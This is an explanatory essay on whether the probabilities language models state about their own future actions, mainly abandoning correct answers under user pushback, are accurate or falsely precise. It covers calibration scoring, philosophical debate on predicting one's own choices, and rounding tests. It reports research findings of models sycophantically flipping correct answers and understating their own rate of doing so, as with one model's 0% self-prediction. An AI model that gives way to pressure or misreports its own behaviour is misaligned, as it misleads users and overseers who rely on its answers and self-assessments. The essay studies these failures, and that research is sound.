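# False precision in the probabilities language models state about their own actions

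## What a model's stated probability is and what it can be checked against

A user or safety researcher can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely it is to deceive someone, break a rule or give in to pressure. The reply is often a percentage. Developers are interested in these percentages because testing a model directly is expensive and covers only a small fraction of the situations that arise in use.

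A model's stated probability of abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back can be checked against how often it does so. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a standard collection covering 57 subjects, and had a scripted user insist that a different option was right. They counted how many of its initially correct answers each model gave up in each subject. Separately, they asked each model in how many out of 100 such situations it would give up a correct answer, allowing only whole numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 0% for every subject.

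### The number as text

A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a digit or two. At each step its network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampler picks one. The model writes a percentage the same way, for example as a "3", then a point, then a "7". In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called a number written this way a verbalised probability. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach percentages to its answers to arithmetic problems, and the trained model appeared to write a figure such as 96% only if that exact token was in its training examples.

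*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people talk about confidence, not how often those people are right. There is some support for this in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, where Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses came with a confidence below one half. The confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

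A model's stated confidence in an answer can be more than text, because it can draw on an evaluation the network has already made. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, while it rated its answers to trivia questions. They found a signal for confidence at the line break right after the answer, some steps before the rating. When they transplanted that signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the rating dropped, although the question and the answer stayed the same. It is less clear whether the 3.7% draws on a similar evaluation, because the study covered answers that were already written, and a model predicting its reaction to a future objection has no finished text to evaluate.

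A token probability is the probability that the network assigns to a piece of text before the sampler picks one. The example contains two. The first is the probability of the string "3.7%", since the model might write "3.7%" on one run and "5%" on the next. The second is the probability that the model writes a letter other than the correct one after the user objects. If the model had to reply with a single letter, and the sampler drew from the network's probabilities unaltered, the second probability would equal the rate at which the model gives in, and anyone with access to the network could read it directly.

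When a model replies in sentences, it can give in through thousands of different replies, and no single token probability covers them all. Lin and colleagues similarly noted that a claim with many paraphrases can have a low probability in each wording. Token probabilities also change with the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held answers from five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. These are reasons not to treat the token probability as the model's true confidence and the written number as an inaccurate report of it.

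The 3.7% is a claim about how often the model takes the action, measured over repeated runs of a defined situation.

### What has to be fixed before 3.7% can be wrong

The claim is too vague to be proved wrong, partly because "pushback" covers many kinds of objection. To study sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven recent models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, comparing each with a matched run that left out the user's objection. On moral questions, a user who voiced a fairly confident contrary opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its verdict by 38.1 percentage points. A user who mildly disputed the answer without offering another raised it by 4.7 points. The choice of questions mattered as much. For Claude Sonnet 5, the contrary opinion added 25.5 points over the whole set, but 91.7 points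 on the ten questions where its own first answers had been most evenly split. Huang and Zhang conclude that a flip rate "has no fixed meaning apart from the settings that produced it". Models also change some answers when nobody has objected, so the claim also needs to specify whether the 3.7% includes those changes.

Even minor details of a prompt can affect how often a model gives in to a user's objection. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited an existing sycophancy benchmark and found that naming an alternative answer in the objection raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. They also moved an instruction about the reply's format from the objection into the question, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less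 often.

The measured rate of a behaviour also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it never does. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives in on 20% of ordinary draws will therefore show 0% at temperature zero, because holding firm is still its most likely reply. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a related effect in refusals of harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the decision changed between random seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one. A self-prediction may therefore be wrong simply because it was made at one temperature and checked at another. Blandfort and Pawar took their predictions at temperature zero but sampled the behaviour under each test's own settings. They acknowledge that the mismatch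 can shift the predicted levels, but consider it harmless for rankings.

A claim about a model's behaviour should include the date of the test, because the model behind a name can change. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), only two of nine providers publish a central list of which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even a fixed version may not behave the same way later. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a model that reasoned before answering on 59% of runs in June and on every run in a configuration recovered later.

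When a model answers in free text rather than multiple choice, someone also has to decide whether its response counts as the predicted action. For example, if the model replies "you may well be right, though I would still lean towards B", it is unclear whether it has abandoned its answer. Larsen had two models grade the same Llama responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. The decision flipped at least once on 32% of prompts by one judge's labels and on 27.3% by the other's.

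The measured rate is still an estimate. Huang and Zhang note that even if 21 draws all agree, a minority answer could have a probability of up to 13%. By the same arithmetic, lowering that ceiling to 3.7% takes about 80 independent runs without a flip. Checking the decimal in the model's reply takes roughly 36,000 runs, enough to estimate a rate near 3.7% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

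### Three things a probability can be about

A model may state a probability for a fact about the world, such as rain in Oslo tomorrow, for the correctness of its own answer, as in "Canberra, 95%", or for its own future action. These probabilities look alike, but researchers check them differently. They check the Oslo forecast against the weather, which the model doesn't affect. They check an answer by comparing the model's output with an answer key. They check a prediction about an action by applying a rule for what counts as that action to the model's output, and they can rerun the situation many times, unlike tomorrow's weather.

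Most of the research concerns confidence in answers, and its findings do not automatically apply to actions. The pushback example involves both, since an answer key determines whether the first answer was correct, but after that only the model's own behaviour matters. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a prompt that concerns only actions. It presents an ethical dilemma and asks for the model's probabilities of taking action A and action B. A companion prompt asks the model to predict the probabilities it would write after reasoning step by step. This is a forecast of another stated probability, so the model could get it right without either number matching what it does.

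Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of training models to be consistent with themselves, offer a way to put answers and actions in one frame. They treat calibration as a model's description of its own behaviour. Before answering a question, the model states a probability q that it will get the question right. It then answers the same question N times, and each aᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The description earns

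score(q, (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N),

where "score" is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true frequency. Pres and colleagues note that the model cannot supply the aᵢ itself, since correctness needs an outside source of truth. For an action the formula carries over with one change: aᵢ is 1 when the model takes the action. The answer key drops out and the counting rule replaces it.

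When a stated probability is about the model's own behaviour, the model could in principle make it true by changing that behaviour. It could make "3.7%" true by giving in 3.7% of the time, whereas it cannot make its answers right 95% of the time by writing "95%". A good score would then show that the number and the behaviour agree, but not which came first. Pres and colleagues distinguish training a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training its behaviour to fit its descriptions. They also warn that training for consistency alone can produce trivial solutions, such as behaviour so cautious that it never contradicts anything, and they want ordinary training objectives alongside it. Lin and colleagues had raised a related worry about answers, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without holding that person's beliefs.

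### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, which is how well the stated probabilities separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not.

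Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − cₘ|

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₘ the number in bin m, cₘ their average stated probability and fₘ the share of them in which the event happened. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared error, with pᵢ for the stated probability and yᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

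Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule that reflects calibration and discrimination together. The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened received a higher number than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

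In 100 invented cases, a model answers a question correctly and then meets pushback. It abandons its answer on 4 of the 80 easy questions and 16 of the 20 hard ones, an overall rate of 20%. Three forecasters predict the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Stated for the easy questions (actual 5%) | Stated for the hard questions (actual 80%) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
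| Understater | 0.7% | 3.7% | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.875 |
| Informed | 5% | 80% | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |

The constant forecaster is calibrated but can't identify the risky questions. The understater ranks the questions exactly as well as the informed forecaster does, but anyone who relied on its 3.7% would be wrong by 76 points. The constant forecaster gets a better Brier score than the understater, which is reasonable for someone who needs the level but unhelpful for someone deciding which questions to check by hand. Blandfort and Pawar report a correlation across conditions for the ranking, and the average error and its direction for the level.

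ECE is a weak check on small probabilities because it usually sorts predictions into ten equal-width bins, which puts 0.7% and 3.7% in the same bin as everything else under 10%. If the probabilities in that bin are too low on average, the score reflects it, but it doesn't show whether events given 3.7% happened more often than events given 0.7%.

### False precision

False precision is stating a number more finely than the information behind it supports, so that rounding it would lose nothing. It concerns granularity, the spacing of the numbers a forecaster uses, and it can occur with or without miscalibration. Had the constant forecaster written 20.37% a hundred times, it would have remained very nearly calibrated, with two decimals that told nobody anything. The understater has both faults. Rounding its 0.7% and 3.7% to 1% and 4% keeps the ranking intact and nudges the Brier score from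 0.188 to 0.187, a tiny improvement. Researchers can run the same rounding test on real forecasts.

Overconfidence is miscalibration in a particular direction. A model is overconfident in its answers when its stated confidence exceeds its actual accuracy. It is overconfident about its own good conduct when the probability it gives for behaving badly is too low. Extra digits do not make a forecast overconfident, but readers may well take them for a sign of careful measurement. There is some reason to doubt that a model's decimals could reflect such measurement, since Blandfort and Pawar found that self-predictions mostly describe AI assistants in general.

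Rounding a bad forecast to a whole number would not make it accurate either. Llama's forecast was already a whole number, 0%, and it stayed the same while the measured rate varied from subject to subject.

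## What a probability for one's own choice can mean

Llama's 0% was a bad forecast. But people are not always forecasting when they give a probability for their own action, and a model might not be either. In "I would do this with probability 0.3", the 0.3 could be a prediction, a statement of how strongly the speaker intends to act, or a plan to decide at random.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, describe a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest two questions: whether the guest will have toast today, and whether the guest expects to order toast tomorrow. If the guest says yes to the first question, that is an order, and the owner can charge for the toast even if the guest doesn't eat it. Saying yes to the second only states an expectation. If that expectation turns out wrong day after day, the owner has some reason to complain but can't charge the guest for the toast.

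A guest who gives a probability of 0.3 for ordering toast tomorrow has made a forecast. One morning can't refute it, but if the guest orders toast on 60 of 100 similar mornings, 0.3 was too low. Such a forecast doesn't require beliefs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that a purely mechanical prediction method can produce useful probabilities without involving anything that people would ordinarily say has beliefs.

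As a declared intention, 0.3 describes how strongly the guest is inclined towards toast this morning. It is wrong if the guest misreports the inclination, but it doesn't have to match any frequency. A guest who leans 70 to 30 against toast every morning, and always follows the stronger inclination, will never order it. Even a firm intention to have toast isn't false if the guest then doesn't order it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, recall Elizabeth Anscombe's point that beliefs are meant to fit the world, while intentions are meant to make the world fit them.

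The guest could also plan to roll a ten-sided die and order toast on a 1, 2 or 3. This plan fails if the die is loaded or the guest ignores the roll. The philosopher James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, notes that people can often decide not to follow the result of such a device. If the guest ignores one in five of the rolls of 1, 2 or 3, they order toast 24% of the time instead of the planned 30%, and the correct forecast would have been 0.24. A language model's sampler already randomises its output, so the model may take an action on 30% of runs without planning to. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can carry out a plan to act at a stated rate.

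### The argument of Spohn and Levi

Some philosophers deny that people can predict a choice while they are making it. Isaac Levi put this as the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Wolfgang Spohn, 1977) gave two reasons for keeping the probabilities of acts out of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. By an act, Spohn meant something the decision maker controls completely. His first reason was that decision makers choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so its probability doesn't affect the choice and nobody could infer it from the choice.

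Spohn's other reason was that nobody has a betting rate for their own acts. A person's betting rate is the highest ratio of price to prize they will accept for a bet, and many theorists treat it as the measure of a probability. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3, for example, should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) reconstructs Spohn's argument with numbers. Suppose act A is worth 4 units less to an agent than the alternative. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A, the gain of 5 outweighs the loss of 4, so the agent takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but the agent refuses it because the gain is only 2. The agent's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not on the ratio.

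Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses betting to reach a different conclusion. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The probabilities an agent uses in making decisions are the agent's fair betting rates.
2. An agent choosing between A and B controls both the act and the bet. An offer of a bet on A therefore creates four options: each act with the bet and each act without it.
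3. An agent who prefers A will pay anything up to the full prize for a bet on A, since the agent can take the bet and then make sure of winning it. The betting rate for A is 1, so the agent must be certain of doing A.
4. An act is available to an agent only if the agent considers it a serious possibility. B is therefore not available.
5. Principles of rational choice are pointless unless they sometimes rule out an available act, and here they have nothing to rule out.

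To put numbers on the third step, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and the bet pays 5 if the agent does A. Even at a price of 4.99, doing A with the bet is worth 10.01, compared with 10 for doing A alone. Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation if they can't set betting rates, though he doesn't consider them contradictory in themselves.

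Spohn did discuss forecasts of later acts, such as saying that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took this as a forecast of whether he would meet circumstances that led him to wear them, such as a warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks, and thought the remark would be out of place once he had to decide. His interpretation suits a broad question, such as how often a model will mislead its users, because nobody knows which situations will come up, but it doesn't suit repeated runs of one fixed prompt, where the circumstances are known and the uncertainty is about the model itself.

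### The replies

Rabinowicz objects to Levi's third step, arguing that being willing to do A and take the bet is not the same as being willing to take the bet on its own. For example, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if there is some doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that his agent controls both the act and the bet, so there is no room for doubt, and that an agent who considers the bet separately is no longer deliberating about the act.

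Levi's answer seems right if probabilities are simply betting rates. Rabinowicz concedes that deliberating agents would then have no probabilities for their options, but he thinks we should give up that assumption. A bet is a bad way to measure an event's probability if offering the bet changes how likely the event is, but the event may still have a probability. Alan Hájek (2016) gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop.

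Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to a price and a prize for a bet on A, and the other party then decides whether the agent must buy or sell it. If the agent has no idea which the other party will choose, the bet gives the agent no reason to do A or to avoid it. Suppose the agent's probability for A is 0.3 and the prize is 10. An agent who judges the deal by its worse side will accept only a price of 3, since buying at 4, for example, would lose 1 on average. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about what the other party will do, so the method has little practical use.

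Hájek rejects several of Levi's other premises. He denies that rational agents must be certain of choosing rationally, since their evidence that they are rational usually leaves some doubt. Even an agent who was certain of choosing rationally might need time to work out which act was rational, and until then both acts would remain serious possibilities. He also denies that an act becomes unavailable once the agent is certain not to do it, since diners who are sure they will order red wine can still order white. If the two wines are equally good and a diner plans to decide by tossing a fair coin, Hájek thinks the diner should give each a probability of one half, which follows from the plan to toss the coin.

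Philosophers have also replied to Spohn's claim that probabilities for acts play no role. Rabinowicz suggests that these probabilities can save time, because an agent needn't think long about an unattractive option they are unlikely to choose. Hájek points out that probabilities also record uncertainty, whether or not decision theory needs them. Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. But in passages that Liu and Price quote from his earlier work, he argues that these probabilities help to explain how decisions cause actions. As an option starts to look better, the agent becomes more confident of deciding on it, and this confidence is self-fulfilling. Joyce thinks the failure of ordinary bets shows only that such probabilities are hard to measure.

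Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words, because Joyce counts as a belief what Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of probability in the 1920s, would have counted as an intention. This diagnosis seems fair. The betting argument does not show that deliberating agents have no probabilities for their options. But a number someone gives while deciding may express how far the decision has gone, and it would then be a mistake to grade it as a forecast.

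### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect its own accuracy if the person or model that will act knows about it. Imagine a model that gives in to pushback on 42% of runs. It now announces a probability q of giving in, and the announcement stays in the conversation when the user objects. Suppose that each percentage point it announces makes it slightly more careful and lowers the rate by 0.4 points:

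rate = 0.42 − 0.4q

If the model announces 42%, the rate falls to 25.2%. The forecast would have been correct if the model had not announced it. An announced probability q is accurate when it equals the resulting rate, so q = 0.42 − 0.4q, which gives q = 0.30. A model that kept announcing the rate from its previous round would go from 42% to 25.2%, then 31.9%, then 29.2%, and gradually approach 30%.

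An announcement could also encourage the behaviour, for instance because the model tries to be consistent with what it wrote. If the rate is 0.06 + 0.8q, the only accurate announcement is again 30%, but the other announcements have very different results.

| Announced probability | Rate if the announcement discourages giving in | Rate if the announcement encourages giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 14% |
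| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 42% | 25.2% | 39.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 70% |

In the last column, a model that announces 80% is off by only 10 points, even though the self-fulfilling announcement is 50 points away. The model would look fairly well calibrated, mostly because its behaviour moved towards the number it announced. If the rate always equalled q, every announcement would come true, so accuracy would be no evidence of self-knowledge.

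Sometimes no forecast a model could announce about its own choice would be accurate. Suppose a model always gives in after announcing a probability below 50% that it will, and never gives in after announcing 50% or more. Every number it could announce would be wrong. This can happen only because the rate at which it gives in jumps at 50%. If that rate changed continuously with the announced number, at least one number would match the rate that followed from announcing it.

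Joyce discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which the forecast is private. You could benefit your country by shooting its king, but 30% of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also makes people more likely to shoot, since 70% of people with it have the nerve, compared with 10% of people without it. Killing the king is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. At first, the expected value of shooting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But the more you lean towards shooting, the more likely it is that you have the lesion, and the worse shooting looks.

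In Brian Skyrms's model of such deliberation, as *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes it, the probability of an act changes in proportion to the act's advantage in expected utility. In Joyce's step-by-step version, deliberation stops when the chance of having the lesion reaches one half, because shooting and refraining are then worth the same. If you hold fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, your probability of shooting ends at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If you instead hold fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, it ends at 0.6. Joyce prefers the first assumption but says he has no principled argument against the second. Since the choice between them changes even the first decimal, a second decimal would be false precision. Joyce also argues that the final number reflects the strength of your motives and is no longer a plain prediction, which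 makes it closer to a declared intention.

### Whether the estimate stays in view

Blandfort and Pawar asked models for their predictions separately from the conversations in which they measured the behaviour, so Spohn and Levi's argument does not apply. Levi accepts that agents can predict their later choices in the same way that they predict other people's, and that someone who is not deliberating can assign probabilities to their own acts.

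Rabinowicz imagined a similar arrangement for measuring an agent's probability for a future act, in which the agent forgets the bet immediately after making it, so that the bet can't become a motive. Such forgetting is far-fetched for people but normal for a model whose conversations share no memory. The announced number can't affect the rate, so it is accurate only if it equals the rate.

If a model states a probability in one conversation and makes the choice in another, the number can be checked as a forecast. It can't guide the choice as an intention or plan would, because the model in the second conversation has no access to it. If the number and the behaviour agree, the reason could be that the same network produced both. The estimate can influence the behaviour if a memory feature or a pasted transcript carries it into the second conversation. Fine-tuning a model on its predictions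 can also change the behaviour.

Even without memory, a model may not have produced its number by forecasting. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price draw on Richard Moran's observation that people normally answer "what am I going to do?" by considering what they have most reason to do. A model might similarly answer a question about its future behaviour by working out how an assistant ought to behave. Llama's 0% would be a sensible answer if the model reached it this way, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it did.

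An estimate that stays in the conversation can influence the choice, because the model computes its next token probabilities from text that includes the estimate. Suppose a model writes "30%" and then gives in on 30% of runs. Researchers can test whether the number influenced the behaviour by changing it to, say, 60% and repeating the runs. If the rate stays at 30%, the number was a good forecast and had no detectable effect on the choice. If the rate rises towards 60%, the original match is weaker evidence that the model could predict itself.

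Spohn and Levi's argument is most relevant when a prompt asks a model to make a choice and, at the same time, estimate how likely it is to make that choice. Liu and Price's guest faces a similar question when, after a week of wrong predictions, the owner sarcastically asks whether the guest will have toast and whether the guest expects to order it today. The guest can hardly answer the second question without deciding whether to have toast.

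## How to test whether extra digits carry information

When a model states a probability as a forecast, researchers can find out whether its last digits carry information by removing them and scoring the forecast again. A single forecast is not enough for this, so they need a whole set. The rounding test has five steps:

1. Collect forecasts and record whether each event happened.
2. Score the forecasts as stated, for example with the Brier score.
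3. Round every forecast to a coarser step, so that 12% becomes 10% when the step is 10 points.
4. Score the rounded forecasts against the same outcomes.
5. Compare the two scores, and repeat with other steps to find where accuracy starts to suffer.

If rounding makes the score clearly worse, the digits carried information. A small change, or none, is harder to interpret, because researchers need to know how much rounding would worsen the score if the digits were fully informative.

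### The cost under the Brier score

Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster states r. The squared error is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, works out the average:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. Stating p exactly adds nothing to this term, so rounding p to r adds (p − r)² on average. The same holds for any calibrated set of forecasts. For example, rounding 12% to 10% adds 0.02² = 0.0004.

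Rounding to the nearest 5 points moves a forecast by at most 2.5 points, so the penalty is at most 0.025² = 0.000625. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, the average penalty is 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002, because the average squared distance from the middle of an interval is its width squared divided by 12. Rounding to whole percentages makes the penalty 25 times smaller. These penalties are tiny compared with the score of 0.25 that someone gets by always stating 50%.

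Luck easily hides differences of this size. Aldous considers a tournament of 100 events that each have a 50% probability. A perfect forecaster states 50% every time and gets a total squared error of 25. A rival who picks 40% or 60% at random is off by 10 points on every question but still has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

The same arithmetic gives the number of forecasts a rounding test needs. Rounding evenly spread forecasts to 5-point steps causes an average loss of 0.0002, but the loss on a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.012. The average therefore reaches twice its standard error only after about 13,000 independent forecasts. A test of rounding to whole percentages needs about 320,000 forecasts.

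### Why rounding matters more near 0 and 1

Under the Brier score, a shift of 2 points costs the same anywhere on the scale. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, it does not. The penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Stating r when the true probability is p adds, on average,

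p ln(p / r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

For small changes, this is close to (p − r)² / (2p(1 − p)). The denominator shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same change gives a larger value there.

| True probability | Stated instead | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 12% | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.0021 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 2% | 0% | 0.0004 | infinite |

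In the last row, the forecaster has ruled out something that happens once in fifty cases. The logarithmic score gives this error an infinite penalty, which is too harsh for many purposes, while the Brier score barely penalises it. Most of the probabilities a model states for its own misbehaviour are likely to be low, so the choice of score can decide the result. Rounding 3.7% to 5% changes either score modestly, but rounding 0.7% to 0% barely changes the Brier score and makes the logarithmic penalty infinite if the misbehaviour ever occurs.

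### The forecasting tournament

The largest rounding test so far used human forecasts of world events. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. Typical questions were whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date and who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

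Friedman and colleagues tested what intelligence analysts lose by using words instead of numbers. They divided the probability scale into bins that matched common ways of speaking and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. Phrases such as "we judge" only indicate that something is more likely than not, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, so every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Official lists of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" make seven, either of equal width or, in the 2015 version, with narrower bins at the ends and in the middle.

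Forecasts on the same question are not independent, so the researchers averaged the scores for each question and calculated the percentage change caused by rounding. This left 380 data points instead of almost 900,000. The table shows the mean increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Mean score before rounding | Seven bins (2015 version) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
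|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most from rounding. Their mean losses look so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001, and rounding that forecast to 25%, the middle of the lower of two bins, makes the score 625 times worse. The medians are more reliable and show the same order among groups.

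Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to more and more bins until the median loss was no longer statistically significant, to find where finer numbers stopped helping. The average was 6.1 bins per question, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. In the study's simplest regression, an otherwise average forecaster outside that group needed fewer than four. Forecasters who were more accurate, had an hour of training in probability or worked in a team tended to need more bins, while education, numeracy and style of thinking made little difference after controlling for accuracy. People who answered more questions also needed more bins, but that may only be because a larger sample makes small losses easier to detect.

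People used many more numbers than this. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that forecasters in the same project used an average of 22 different probabilities in the second year and 30 in each of the next two. About a quarter of all forecasts in the 2018 study were not multiples of 5%.

Rounding low probabilities had mixed results. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts up to 14% and rounded them to about 7%, the middle of that bin, the superforecasters' median loss was 32.2%. For the whole pool, the median score improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Many ordinary forecasters had been too sure that things would not happen, and rounding up protected them. An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), likewise reports that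 narrow bins at the ends of the scale improved many estimates by guarding against overconfidence.

The study is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than official phrases allow, even in a subject as unpredictable as world politics. It doesn't provide evidence for decimals, because the finest scale it considered was whole percentages. It also doesn't show how finely a language model can distinguish probabilities. The useful number of bins depended heavily on the forecaster's skill, so a model's digits need to be tested separately.

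### Digits that exaggerate

Lewis (2023) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that these thresholds don't mark the point where extra digits become worthless. Rounding can cause a real loss that is too small to reach statistical significance, especially for weaker forecasters, who have less accuracy to lose. Lewis also doubts that people think in a fixed number of equal steps. Someone torn between 10% and 15% might express that hesitation by saying 12%. Even a superforecaster probably can't reliably tell 42% from 43%, but events given 43% may still happen slightly more often.

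This seems right, and the rounding test has a further weakness that more data would not cure. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to half of a large set of events and 12% to the other half, and a researcher rounds both to 10%. The result depends on how far the events really differ:

| Frequency of events given 8% | Frequency of events given 12% | Effect of rounding on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | worse by 0.0004 |
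| 9% | 11% | no change |
| 10% | 10% | better by 0.0004 |

In the middle row, the digits carry information because the events given 12% happen more often. But the stated probabilities differ by more than the actual frequencies do, and the resulting error exactly cancels the benefit of the extra digits. If the actual gap were slightly smaller, rounding would improve the score even though the events given 12% still happened more often. Lewis therefore goes too far in claiming that rounding an informative forecast should never make it more accurate.

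*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, adds two terms that separately measure the effects of forecasts differing within a bin. The variance of the forecasts within the bin makes the score worse. Their covariance with the outcomes makes it better when higher forecasts go with more frequent events. Rounding each forecast to its bin's average removes both terms, so a rounding test measures only the difference between them.

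To find out whether the digits carry any information, a researcher should look at the covariance, for example by shuffling the forecasts at random within each bin and scoring them again. In the example, shuffling makes the score worse by 0.0008 in the first row and 0.0004 in the second, and changes nothing in the third. Rounding tests whether someone who takes the numbers at face value would do better without the last digits, which is a more practical question.

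Lewis advises keeping the digits and adding how far the estimate might move, as in "12%, but another five hours of work would probably shift it by 6 points". Rounding 12% to 10% too early also carries an error of one sixth into any later multiplication. That is a good reason for careful forecasters to keep their second digit, but a weaker one for a model that writes 3.7% on one run and 5% on the next when its behaviour hasn't changed. If a model's forecasts cluster on a few round numbers, as its confidence in answers tends to, a test that rounds them finely may also change little.

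### Adding noise to the log-odds

*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) proposes replacing rounding altogether. One objection is that rounding can improve a forecast by luck. If a forecaster gave 75% to an event that happened, rounding up to 77% improves the score, so in small sets of forecasts the score rises and falls as the rounding gets coarser. Another is that very coarse rounding pushes every forecast to 50%, which helps forecasters who are worse than chance. But niplav concedes that the fluctuations average out in large sets, and it seems reasonable that 50% should beat a forecast that is worse than chance.

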